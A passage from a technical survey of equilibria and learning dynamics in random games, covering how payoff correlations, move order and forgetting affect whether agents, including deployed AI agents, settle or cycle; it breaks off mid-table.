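$$Aw = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ \vdots\\ 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An internal equilibrium exists only if all the $w_i$ have the same sign, and the shares are then proportional to the $w_i$. If the payoffs are independent and symmetric around zero, reversing the sign of every payoff earned against strategy $i$ gives an equally likely game in which only $w_i$ has changed sign. All $2^n$ patterns of signs are therefore equally likely, and in two of them all the signs are the same. The probability of an internal equilibrium is $2/2^n = 2^{1-n}$, or 1 in 512 for 10 strategies.

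A population in which everyone uses the same strategy is much more likely to be an equilibrium. Each strategy is the best reply to itself with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of such equilibria is one for any $n$. With 10 strategies, 65% of games have at least one.

Other equilibria fall between these extremes and contain only some of the strategies. Duong and Han's survey reports that when payoffs are drawn from uniform, normal or similar distributions, almost all evolutionarily stable strategies use only $o(n)$ of the $n$ available strategies, so the fraction in use tends to zero as $n$ grows. Even if a company offers its agents hundreds of strategies, a stable mix will probably contain only a small fraction of them. The theorem requires independent payoffs, and the survey lists correlated payoffs as an open problem.

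The number of internal equilibria can also be a poor guide to stability when several populations interact. *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) studies populations with two strategies each, whose members interact within and across populations. It compares two forms of interaction, called diversity games and exclusive games. Internal equilibria are equally likely in both, but the populations can return to one after a small disturbance only in exclusive games. In the paper's simulations, three populations had internal equilibria less often than two did, but had several stable outcomes more often.

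### Correlation within a strategy removes internal equilibria

So far, A's advantage in one team composition has been unrelated to its advantage in another. Duong and colleagues instead let every pair of advantages have the same within-strategy correlation $r$, between 0 and 1. One way to construct such advantages is

$$\beta_k = \sqrt{r}\,Z + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $Z$ is a random number shared by all compositions, and the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent random numbers for each composition. All have mean 0 and variance 1. At $r = 1$ only $Z$ remains, so one tool is better in every composition and there are no internal equilibria.

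For pairs, we need the probability that $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ have opposite signs. In the geometric picture, the curve now covers an angle of $\arccos(r)$ instead of a right angle, so

$$E(r, 2) = \frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}.$$

This is 1/2 at $r = 0$ and 1/3 at $r = 0.5$. For larger groups, the integral keeps its form but $H$ becomes

$$H_r(u,w) = (1-r)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{k}^2 u^k w^k + r\,(1+u)^{d-1}(1+w)^{d-1}.$$

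Duong and colleagues prove that the expected number falls as $r$ rises, for every group size. The expected number of stable equilibria falls with it, because it is still half the total. They also sampled a million games for each of several settings, and the averages agreed with the formula. Evaluating it gives approximately:

| Group size $d$ | $r = 0$ | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
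| 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 600 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters for pairs, but it removes almost half of the equilibria in groups of 600. For $0 < r < 1$ and large $d$, the approximation is

$$E(r,d) \approx 0.89\, d^{1/4}\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}}.$$

The number thus grows like $d^{1/4}$ instead of $d^{1/2}$, for roughly the following reason. At any state $x$ away from the extremes, A's average advantage depends mainly on about $\sqrt{d}$ team compositions. Averaging over these largely cancels the composition-specific parts $\varepsilon_k$, leaving a term of size about $d^{-1/4}$. This term can offset the shared part only if $Z$ is within about $d^{-1/4}$ of zero, which has probability of order $d^{-1/4}$. When it does, the game has about $\sqrt{d}$ internal equilibria, as with independent advantages.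 Multiplying this number by the probability gives $d^{1/4}$. The average therefore includes a small share of games with many internal equilibria, while most games have few or none.

Duong and colleagues call their derivation formal, meaning that they approximate parts of the integral without proving that the errors vanish. Their printed formula has a coefficient of 0.44, which is half the correct value because the last step omits a factor of 2. At $d = 100$ and $r = 0.5$, the printed formula gives 1.4 equilibria, the corrected one gives 2.8, and the exact integral gives about 2.2. Their table of errors matches the corrected coefficient and shows that the approximation is still 18% too high at $d = 600$ with the same $r$.

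### Which payoff correlations matter

The correlation $r$ describes advantages, but an analyst is more likely to know something about the payoffs themselves. Duong and colleagues prove a lemma that connects the two. Suppose all payoffs have the same variance, and define four correlations:

- $r_a$, between A's payoffs in two different team compositions;
- $r_b$, the same for B;
- $r_{ab}$, between A's payoff in one composition and B's payoff in another;
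- $r'_{ab}$, between A's and B's payoffs in the same composition.

Then

$$r = \frac{r_a + r_b - 2r_{ab}}{2(1 - r'_{ab})}.$$

Suppose both tools call the same language model, and the unknown quality of that model accounts for half the variance of every payoff. The rest is independent. All four correlations are then 0.5, and

$$r = \frac{0.5 + 0.5 - 2(0.5)}{2(1-0.5)} = 0.$$

A better model raises both tools' payoffs equally, so the increase cancels when we subtract one payoff from the other. Teams of 100 still have 6.7 internal equilibria on average, even though all the payoffs are substantially correlated with each other.

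Now suppose instead that each tool has its own unknown quality, unrelated to the other's, and that this accounts for half the variance. Then $r_a = r_b = 0.5$ as before, but $r_{ab} = r'_{ab} = 0$, and

$$r = \frac{0.5 + 0.5 - 0}{2(1-0)} = 0.5.$$

The average falls to 2.2. A's payoffs are equally correlated with one another in both examples, so this correlation alone does not determine the number of equilibria.

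A payoff can also have a part that depends on the team composition but is the same for both tools, for instance if teams with many A-users get easier projects. This part cancels too. If $s$ is the variance due to a tool's own quality in all compositions, and $e$ is the variance specific to one tool in one composition, the lemma reduces to

$$r = \frac{s}{s+e}.$$

When agents run on the same model, their shared strengths and weaknesses therefore reduce the number of internal equilibria only if they favour one strategy over the other across different groups.

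Duong and colleagues suggest that less correlated payoffs promote behavioural diversity. But with two strategies, a population at any internal equilibrium uses both, however many such equilibria the game has. More internal equilibria mean more possible splits between A and B, and the starting point may matter more.

### Correlation between players changes the number of pure equilibria

The competition parameter $\Gamma$ describes how different players' payoffs in the same outcome are correlated. In a pure equilibrium, each player's payoff is the best they can get given what the others do. If payoffs are positively correlated, an outcome that is unusually good for one player is probably good for the others too, so more outcomes are equilibria. Negative correlation reduces the number of equilibria.

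In 2000, Rinott and Scarsini studied random games in which payoffs in different outcomes are independent, but the players' payoffs within one outcome are Gaussian, with the same correlation between every pair of players. According to Amiet and colleagues, they proved that as the number of players or actions grows, the number of pure equilibria tends to zero if the correlation is negative, follows the Poisson distribution if it is zero, and grows without limit if it is positive.

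For two players, a rough calculation shows how fast this happens. An outcome is a pure equilibrium when both payoffs are about as high as the best of $N$ draws. With Gaussian payoffs, the probability of this is about $N^{-2/(1+\Gamma)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since there are $N^2$ outcomes, the expected number changes with $N$ roughly like

$$N^{2\Gamma/(1+\Gamma)}.$$

The exponent is 2/3 at $\Gamma = 0.5$, zero at $\Gamma = 0$ and $-2$ at $\Gamma = -0.5$.

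The model of Mimun and colleagues, in which the second player's payoff copies the first's with probability $p$ in each outcome, has an exact formula for any number of actions. Let the players have $K_A$ and $K_B$ actions. An outcome with independent payoffs is an equilibrium with probability $1/(K_A K_B)$. If the payoffs are identical, the single shared number only has to exceed the $K_A - 1$ alternatives of one player and the $K_B - 1$ alternatives of the other. It is the highest of $K_A + K_B - 1$ independent draws with probability $1/(K_A + K_B - 1)$. Adding up over all outcomes, Mimun and colleagues obtain

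$$E = p\,\frac{K_A K_B}{K_A + K_B - 1} + (1-p).$$

With 10 actions each, the first fraction is $100/19 = 5.26$, so the expected number of pure equilibria is 1 at $p = 0$, 3.1 at $p = 0.5$ and 5.3 at $p = 1$. When both players have $K$ actions and $K$ is large, the expected number grows like $pK/2$, so even a small overlap of interests produces many equilibria if $K$ is large enough.

For zero-sum games with 10 actions each, the probability of a pure equilibrium is

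$$\frac{(10!)^2}{19!} \approx 0.0001.$$

So a random game of this size between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent with completely opposed interests would almost never have a pure equilibrium.

*Statistical mechanics of random two-player games* finds that the total number of Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, also rises with the correlation between the players' payoffs. When this correlation is high enough, exponentially many equilibria give both players very high payoffs, although these are an exponentially small fraction of the total. For games with many agents, *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) proves that the probability that a pure equilibrium exists tends to one if the correlation between the agents' payoffs is positive and bounded away from zero.

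In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, the number of pure equilibria rises with the correlation between the two players' payoffs, but the typical payoff at a pure equilibrium stays the same to leading order for every correlation above $-1$.

Positive correlation can therefore remove or add equilibria, depending on which payoffs are correlated. High within-strategy correlation removes internal equilibria because it makes one strategy better in most groups. If payoffs are positively correlated between players, one outcome is more likely to suit every player, so there are more pure equilibria.

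The two correlations are not always independent of each other, however. Suppose members of a population meet in pairs and choose between A and B. In a zero-sum game, an A-user and a B-user who meet have opposite payoffs, and two users of the same strategy both get zero. A's advantage over B is then the same against either opponent, so $r = 1$ and there is no internal equilibrium. In a common-interest game, an A-user and a B-user who meet get the same payoff. This payoff raises A's advantage against B-users and lowers it against A-users, which gives $r = -0.5$ if the payoffs are otherwise independent. The probability of an internal equilibrium is then

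$$\frac{\arccos(-0.5)}{\pi} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

In this small game, aligned interests raise the frequency of internal equilibria above the 1/2 for independent payoffs, because alignment changes $r$ as well as $\Gamma$.

### Noise around a known social dilemma

*On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the payoffs of known games in which two agents each cooperate or defect. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets $S$ and the defector gets $T$.

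The values of $S$ and $T$ determine the game:

| Game | $T$ | $S$ | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | Defect | Defect |
| Snow-Drift | above 1 | above 0 | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | below 1 | below 0 | Cooperate | Defect |
| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Chen and colleagues draw $T$, $S$ or both from normal distributions. They also add mutation: an agent that would have copied one strategy ends up with the other with probability $q$. If $x$ is the share of cooperators, $f_C$ and $f_D$ are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, and $\bar f$ is the population average, the replicator-mutator equation is

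$$\dot{x} = (1-q)\,x f_C + q\,(1-x) f_D - x\bar{f}.$$

For $0 < q < 1/2$, this equation can have one, two or three equilibria. One of them is always $x = 0$, where everyone defects, because the payoff of mutual defection is set to exactly zero. Mutants appear in proportion to the payoffs of the agents they come from, so a population of defectors, which earns nothing, produces no mutants. With a positive payoff for mutual defection, a few cooperators would keep appearing.

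Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with $S = -0.5$ and an uncertain $T$, which has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The formulas of Chen and colleagues give these probabilities:

| Mutation rate $q$ | One equilibrium | Two equilibria | Three equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 69% | 0% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 34% | 50% | 16% |

The 31% in the first row is the probability that $T$ falls below 1. The average payoffs describe a Prisoner's Dilemma, but games drawn with $T < 1$ are Stag Hunts, in which widespread cooperation can sustain itself. These games have three equilibria: universal defection, a stable state with many cooperators, and an unstable state between them. Errors in copying make cooperation harder to sustain, and at $q = 0.1$ only 19% of games have a stable cooperative state.

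When $q = 0.25$ and $T$ is above 1.5, defectors earn so much from exploiting cooperators that many agents copy them, and enough of these copies mutate into cooperators to keep cooperation present. Universal defection becomes unstable, and the only other equilibrium is a mix of the two strategies. The number of equilibria therefore does not always fall as mutation increases. For $S = -0.5$, the probability of three equilibria decreases until $q \approx 0.29$, rises until $q = 1/3$ and then decreases again.

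It also matters which payoff is uncertain. In a Snow-Drift game with $S = 0.5$ and $T$ drawn as above, the probability of exactly two equilibria is at least 97.7% at every mutation rate. If instead $T$ is fixed at 1.5 and $S$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, that probability is 69% at low mutation rates and rises towards 98% as $q$ approaches 1/2. At low mutation rates, the number of equilibria depends mainly on the sign of $S$, which determines whether a lone cooperator does better than a defector among defectors. For this game, an analyst who can measure only one of the two payoffs more precisely should measure $S$.

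## Whether switching to the best reply reaches an equilibrium

Under best-response dynamics, agents take turns switching to their best reply. Whether this leads to a pure equilibrium depends on the number of players, on how their payoffs are correlated and on the order in which they move.

### A game with both an equilibrium and a cycle

Suppose two agents, P and Q, each choose one of three servers. The table gives P's payoff first and Q's second.

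| | Q on server 1 | Q on server 2 | Q on server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P on server 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| P on server 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| P on server 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 0 | 4, 4 |

As long as P and Q use only servers 1 and 2, P does better sharing a server with Q, and Q does better alone. Both gain from sharing server 3, and the only pure equilibrium is for both to use it.

If both agents start on server 1 and Q moves first, Q switches to server 2, P follows, Q returns to server 1 and P follows again. They repeat this cycle forever and earn 2 each on average, half of what they would get on server 3. Neither agent tries server 3, because it is never the best reply to an opponent on server 1 or 2.

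When P starts on server 1 and Q on server 3, the result depends on who moves first. If P does, it joins Q and they reach the equilibrium. If Q does, it goes to server 2 and the cycle begins. The first mover gives up its initial action, so only the other agent's initial action matters. Of the 18 combinations of starting outcome and first mover, 6 lead to the equilibrium and 12 to the cycle.

The agents can escape if they accept any improvement instead of only the best reply. Under better-response dynamics, a randomly drawn agent switches to a random action among those with a higher payoff than its current one. When P is on server 1 and Q on server 2, P gets 1. It could get 3 on server 2 or 2 on server 3, so it moves to server 3 half of the time. If Q is drawn next, it joins P there. The agents escape with probability 1/4 each time they pass through this outcome, so they eventually reach the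 equilibrium.

### Two players with independent payoffs

In large random games with two players, this difference between best and better replies is typical. Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza (2020), in *When "Better" is better than "Best"*, study games in which each player has $K$ actions and all payoffs are independent draws from one continuous distribution. They prove that the probability that best replies reach a pure equilibrium is at most

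$$\frac{1}{K} + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{K}},$$

which tends to zero as $K$ grows. Under better replies, the probability tends to $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. This is also the limiting probability that a pure equilibrium exists, so better replies almost always find one if there is one. The theorem puts no limit on how long they take.

Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, derive the exact probability for best replies:

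$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{2K}\;\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{\lfloor i/2\rfloor}{K}\right),$$

where $\lfloor i/2\rfloor$ is $i/2$ rounded down. For large $K$ it is close to $\sqrt{\pi/K}$. Evaluating it gives:

| Actions per player | A pure equilibrium exists | Best replies reach one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 67% | 48% |
| 100 | 64% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6% |

Each player has exactly one best reply to each action of the other, so if a player returns to an action it has used before, the other replies as it did last time and the pair is in a cycle. With $K$ actions, such a repeat typically occurs after order $\sqrt{K}$ moves, or about 17 moves for $K = 100$. Repeats come this early for the same reason that a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. Each move before the repeat has a $1/K$ chance of landing on an equilibrium, so the total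 chance of reaching one is of order $\sqrt{K}/K = 1/\sqrt{K}$.

Better replies are much less likely to get trapped, because a trap must have no improving move that leads out of it. In the smallest possible trap, each player alternates between two actions. For best replies, each move along the cycle only has to be the best one available, and a game with 10 actions per player contains 0.4 such cycles on average. For better replies, each player's two actions must also be its top two against each of the opponent's two actions, or the player could improve by switching to a third. The average number of such traps is then at most 1/2,025. Large traps are also unlikely if the game has a pure equilibrium, because in many outcomes a player would have to prefer its current action to its equilibrium action.

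### How shared interests change the result

Mimun and colleagues study a model in which the second player's payoff copies the first's with probability $p$ in each outcome. As the number of actions grows, the probability that switching to the best reply reaches an equilibrium tends to zero if $p = 0$ and to one for any positive $p$.

Suppose P has just switched to its best reply, so its payoff is the highest of $K$ draws. If Q's payoff in this outcome is unrelated to P's, it is also Q's best with probability $1/K$. But if Q gets the same payoff as P, the outcome is Q's best whenever that payoff exceeds the $K-1$ payoffs Q could get by switching. This happens about half the time, because the payoff is already the highest of $K$ draws. Each move therefore reaches an equilibrium with probability of about $p/2$, however large $K$ is.

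The agents then need about $2/p$ moves to find an equilibrium, and with $K$ actions they start repeating themselves after on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ moves. At $p = 0.1$, they need about 20 moves. With 100 actions, they often enter a cycle before finding an equilibrium, and a rough calculation gives a 60% chance that they find one. With 10,000 actions, the chance is about 98%, compared with 1.8% at $p = 0$.

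Mimun and colleagues' proof relies on runs of consecutive outcomes in which the payoffs coincide. After $s$ such moves, the common payoff is the highest of roughly $sK$ draws, and the probability that someone can still improve on it is of order $1/s$. Their theorem allows $p$ to shrink as $K$ grows, provided that $\log p/\log K$ tends to zero, so it covers $p = 1/\log K$ but not $p = K^{-0.1}$. The rough argument suggests that best replies would also reach an equilibrium when $p = K^{-0.1}$, since $2/p$ is still far below $\sqrt{K}$. When the payoffs always coincide, the agents need $e - 1 \approx 1.7$ moves on average in large games.

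The jump at zero depends on payoffs being exactly equal in some outcomes. With Gaussian payoffs and a positive competition parameter $\Gamma$, they are only similar, and an outcome is a pure equilibrium with probability of about $K^{-2/(1+\Gamma)}$, as estimated earlier. Since P's payoff is already its best with probability $1/K$, the chance that a best reply by P lands on an equilibrium is about

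$$K \times K^{-2/(1+\Gamma)} = K^{-(1-\Gamma)/(1+\Gamma)}.$$

Over $\sqrt{K}$ moves, this adds up to a large number only if $\Gamma > 1/3$. This estimate is heuristic, but it fits the simulations of Pangallo and colleagues, in which cycles come to dominate as the number of actions grows unless $\Gamma$ is large and positive. Knowing only that two agents' payoffs are weakly correlated therefore isn't enough to conclude that best replies will settle.

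In a potential game, best replies always reach a pure equilibrium. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) proves that in any finite game, best and better replies lead to a set of approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. The closer the game is to a potential game, the smaller $\varepsilon$ is. The result needs no assumption about how the payoffs arose, but it is only useful if the game is close to a potential game.

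### Do best-reply cycles predict what other learners do?

Few agents would follow the best-reply rule exactly. Pangallo and colleagues tested whether its cycles are nevertheless a guide to other ways of learning. For each game they estimated how often best replies fail by

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{C}{C + n_1},$$

where $C$ is the number of actions per player that belong to cycles and $n_1$ is the number of pure equilibria. The three-server game has $C = 2$ and $n_1 = 1$, which gives $\mathcal{F} = 2/3$, the same as the 12 out of 18 counted above.

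They drew 1,000 random games with 20 actions per player and ran six learning rules from 100 random starting points in each game. The rules were reinforcement learning, fictitious play (best replies to the opponent's average past behaviour), replicator dynamics, two versions of experience-weighted attraction (a rule based on softmax choice), and a forward-looking version in which each player anticipates the other's next step. They grouped the games by the number and length of their cycles and compared $\mathcal{F}$ with the average rate of non-convergence in each group. The weighted $R^2$ was above 0.75 for every rule.

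This is strong evidence about averages but weaker evidence about individual games. The rules often disagreed, and learners sometimes failed to converge even in games without any best-reply cycle. Some rules also settled on mixed equilibria, which best replies cannot do, so $\mathcal{F}$ overstated how often fictitious play failed to converge. Near-ties are another source of error. In one of the paper's examples, a player in a cycle gets 16 from its best reply and 15 from an action that leads to the equilibrium, and a learner with some inertia or noise may well take the second. When the researchers set every best-reply payoff to 1 and all others to 0, which removes near-ties, the correlation came close to 1 for all rules except fictitious play.

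Of the games they studied with 30 actions per player and independent payoffs, 84% have at least one cycle and 48% have both cycles and pure equilibria. The average $\mathcal{F}$ is 0.70, and the exact formula of Heinrich and colleagues also gives a failure rate of 70%. Cycles are more common when players have opposed interests. With a payoff correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% of games have no cycle, even with just 10 actions per player.

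However, a typical game has few cycles. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* finds that with independent payoffs and $n$ actions per player, the expected number of cycles in which each player uses $\ell$ actions is close to $1/\ell$ for small $\ell$. The expected total, counting pure equilibria as the shortest cycles, grows like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln n$, so a hundredfold increase in the number of actions adds only about 2.3 cycles. But the longest cycle uses on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ actions per player, compared with one for a pure equilibrium, so more starting points lead to longer cycles than to pure equilibria.

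The same paper compares several families of games. Zero-sum games have about as many cycles of each longer length as games with independent payoffs, but they almost never have a pure equilibrium, so the players almost always end up in one of these longer cycles. In symmetric games, where both players face the same payoff table, the total number of cycles grows faster, like $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln n$. Common-interest games have no cycles apart from the equilibria.

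### The order of moves

Heinrich and colleagues point out that with two players, choosing who moves next at random leads to the same outcomes as alternating, but takes about twice as long. After P moves to its best reply, only Q can want to change, so P stays put if it gets another turn.

With three or more players, several may want to switch at the same time, and the outcome can depend on who switches first. Suppose a leader L and a follower F each use service A or B. F wants to be on the same service as L, and L wants to avoid F. A third agent, M, can offer discounts that make B the better choice for L and A the better choice for F. M gains from offering them only while L and F are on different services. In the only pure equilibrium, M offers the discounts, L uses B and F uses A.

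If L and F both start on A with no discounts, agents moving in the fixed rotation M, L, F never settle. M does nothing because L and F are together, then L moves to B and F follows. M again does nothing, L returns to A and F follows. This repeats because M's turn always comes just after F has caught up. In the opposite rotation (M, F, L), M's second turn comes just after L has moved to B. M then offers the discounts, and the agents reach the equilibrium. If the order is random, M eventually gets a turn while L and F are apart, and the agents settle.

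Heinrich and colleagues prove that in large games with independent payoffs a fixed rotation almost always fails. Let $n$ be the number of players and let $q$ be the number of combinations of actions of all players except the one with the most actions. For $n > 2$, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium lies between

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n\,q}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{6n\sqrt{\ln q}}{\sqrt{q}}.$$

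For 30 agents with two actions each, $q = 2^{29}$ and the upper bound is 3.5%. If the agents switch in a random order, the probability of reaching an equilibrium tends to 63% as the number of two-action agents grows, because they almost always find a pure equilibrium if there is one. Amiet and colleagues proved this in the paper on tied payoffs discussed earlier. They also showed that the agents reach an equilibrium with high probability if the probability that two payoffs are equal is positive but below about 0.68.

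For more than two actions, Heinrich and colleagues had only simulations, which suggested the same result. They also tried orders of play between the two extremes, in which three players repeat a fixed list that names some of them more than once. The longer the random part of the list, the more often the players reached an equilibrium, but the longer they took to reach it.

Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, have since supplied much of the missing proof. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best replies, taken in a suitable order, can lead from any outcome that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. As the number of actions grows, the share of games with a pure equilibrium that are not connected approaches 100% for two players, about 1.3% for three and 0.002% for four. As the number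 of players grows, this share approaches zero, however many actions they have.

In a connected game, a simple rule called best response with inertia is certain to reach an equilibrium. In every round, each player either switches to its best reply or, with some probability, keeps its current action. Sometimes only one player moves, and eventually a series of these single moves follows a path to an equilibrium. Each player needs to know only its own payoffs and everyone's last actions. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule using so little information succeeds in every game that has a pure equilibrium. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) note that games where such rules fail exist for any number of players from three upwards. Their theorem shows that these games are rare among large random games.

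Even players with identical interests can fail to reach an equilibrium if they all switch to their best replies at the same time. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) study this case in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*. With two players and enough actions, the players start alternating between two outcomes within $\ln\varepsilon/\ln(3/4)$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For a probability of 95%, this is about 10 steps.

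This happens because simultaneous moves split the process into two separate chains. P's action at one step determines Q's at the next, which determines P's at the step after that, while Q's action at the first step starts the other chain. Each chain reaches an equilibrium, but a large common-interest game has many, so the two chains usually reach different ones. At every step from then on, P plays its part of one equilibrium while Q plays its part of the other.

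In simulations with three or more players, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues find that the probability that simultaneous best replies reach an equilibrium approaches one as the number of actions grows. Their results for both cases also hold when payoffs are highly correlated but not identical. These results don't apply to the two-service game, where 1,000 agents that all switch at once overshoot forever. The two-service game is also a potential game with many players, but each agent has only two actions, and the payoffs follow a regular pattern instead of being independent across outcomes.

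### Which order do deployed AI agents resemble?

These theorems are about abstract players, so we can only infer how they apply to deployed AI agents. The sources mention AI only in passing. For example, Johnston and colleagues cite debates between AI models as games with very many actions, because the models choose among possible texts.

Agents that reconsider whenever a user gives them a task probably come closest to revising in a random order, because users act at different times. Agents that run on a schedule come closer to taking turns in a fixed order. If a pricing agent always runs at midnight and its competitors run at one and two o'clock, they could stay in a cycle that a random order would break. Adding random delays to the schedule would be a simple precaution.

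A model update is different because it can change the behaviour of many agents at once. For example, if a new version makes all 1,000 agents in the two-service game pick whichever service was faster at the last reading, they will overshoot as already described. Releasing it gradually would only postpone this, because once all the agents have the new version, they react to the same readings at the same moment.

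It helps if the agents switch at different times, as they do under best response with inertia. If each agent had only a 1% chance of reconsidering after a reading, about 8 of the 800 agents on B would move in the first round. Near the equilibrium, the population would overshoot by a few agents, but it would eventually stop at exactly 600 on A.

Updates could also effectively reduce the number of players. Suppose two companies each run 500 agents and choose a single policy for all of them, revising it with each new version to suit the company as a whole. The game then has two players, and if their payoffs are independent and each has many possible policies, they will probably end up in a cycle. Random release dates wouldn't help, since the order of moves doesn't matter with two players. With a third company, a random order would probably lead to a pure equilibrium if one exists.

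However, updates need not be best replies. A developer may release a new version to improve coding or safety, and the agents' choices in some market may change as a side effect. The theorems would then describe at most what the agents do between updates, and each update would give them a new starting point.

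## When gradual learning settles, and when it cycles or becomes chaotic

A softmax learner changes its strategy gradually and keeps trying actions that have done worse, unlike an agent that follows best-response dynamics. In games with random payoffs, whether softmax learners settle depends mainly on how fast they forget, how much their interests conflict and how many there are.

### Experience-weighted learning

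Economists often model gradual learning with experience-weighted attraction, a rule that Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced and fitted to people's choices in simple games. The version that Galla and Farmer use is softmax learning in separate rounds, with three steps in each:

1. The agent works out the payoff $F_i$ that each action $i$ would have earned on average against the other players' current behaviour, including actions it didn't take.
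2. It lets a fraction $\alpha$ of each old score fade and adds the new payoff, so that $Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + F_i(t)$.
3. It picks action $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$.

Suppose action A always pays 1 and action B pays 0, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and all scores starting at zero. A's score is 1 after one round and 1.9 after two, and it approaches 10, where forgetting cancels out each new payoff. The probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 62%, then 72%, and eventually 99.3%. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the probability approaches the same 99.3% but takes about ten times as long.

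The general rule has more parameters, including one that sets how much weight an agent gives to payoffs it could have received but didn't. Galla and Farmer give these full weight, although fits to human data put the weight anywhere between 0 and 0.94. They also assume that agents play many rounds between updates, so that luck averages out and the process becomes deterministic.

Combining steps 2 and 3 and taking logarithms gives

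$$\frac{\ln x_i(t+1) - \ln x_i(t)}{\beta} = F_i(t) - \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\ln x_i(t) - c(t),$$

where $c(t)$ is the same for every action and keeps the probabilities summing to one. If we shrink $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together and measure time in units of $1/\beta$, the left-hand side becomes a rate of change. The result is the softmax equation from the first section, in which the only learning parameter is the memory loss $\lambda = \alpha/\beta$. Payoffs enter the rule only after multiplication by $\beta$, so doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving $\lambda$.

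This limit describes agents that take small steps. In the two-service game with $\lambda = 2$, agents with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$ settle with 555 of them on A. Agents with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ have the same $\lambda$, but they remember only the latest delays and all react to them at once. The number on A eventually alternates between about 195 and 883. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compare three step-by-step learning models that all become the replicator dynamics as the steps shrink. They find that with larger steps the models can behave very differently from one another, even in symmetric games with two actions.

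### One population with random payoffs

The physicists Manfred Opper and Sigurd Diederich studied the replicator dynamics of a single large population with random payoffs. In their model, common strategies also suffer a penalty, which the literature calls co-operation pressure. In simple units, strategy $i$ earns

$$F_i(x) = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j - k\,x_i,$$

where the $a_{ij}$ are random payoffs with standard deviation 1, drawn once, and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty acts like congestion at the two services. As Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, summarise the result of 1992, the dynamics become unstable when the pressure falls below a certain level. Above that level, the population approaches the same resting point from any initial mix of all the strategies.

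For a large number $N$ of strategies, the standard calculation puts the boundary at

$$k = (1+\Gamma)\sqrt{N/2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the correlation between the two payoffs when a user of one strategy meets a user of another. With 200 strategies and unrelated payoffs, this is $k = 10$, so a strategy that 2% of the population uses loses 0.2. The square root appears for much the same reason as in May's ecosystems. Each strategy's average payoff combines $N$ random numbers with weights of about $1/N$, so it varies by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a typical penalty of $k/N$ has to be comparable. At the boundary, half of the strategies have died out.

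In a common-interest game ($\Gamma = 1$), adaptation always raises a single function of the population state, as in any potential game. *Rank abundance relations in evolutionary dynamics of random replicators* (2008) relates the stable region to this function, which has only one well-defined optimum there. Below the region's boundary there are many optima, and the initial mix determines which one the population reaches. For other values of $\Gamma$ no such function exists in general, and below the boundary the population may never settle. In a zero-sum game ($\Gamma = -1$) the boundary is at zero, so even a tiny penalty is enough for the population to settle.

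Populations below the boundary still have equilibria. Galla's *Two-population replicator dynamics and number of Nash equilibria in random matrix games* studies two populations that play against each other. Under strong pressure, there is one Nash equilibrium and the replicator dynamics converge to it. Under weak pressure, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of strategies, and the populations' long-run behaviour does not resemble a typical equilibrium. Zero-sum games are again an exception.

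### Two players with many actions

Galla and Farmer studied forgetting instead of a penalty on common strategies. Forgetting also holds back actions that an agent already uses often, because their high scores fade fastest. In the 50-move games described earlier, the state of play is two lists of 50 probabilities. Each list must sum to one, which leaves 98 free numbers. Galla and Farmer fixed $\beta$ at 0.01, varied $\alpha$ and the competition parameter $\Gamma$, and ran at least 10 random games for each setting. To detect chaos, they measured whether nearby starting points moved together or apart.

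They considered only values of $\Gamma$ from −1 to 0, which they expected to be more realistic than positive ones. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, also covered positive values, and their simulations complete the map:

| Players' interests | High $\lambda$ (fast forgetting) | Low $\lambda$ (long memory) |
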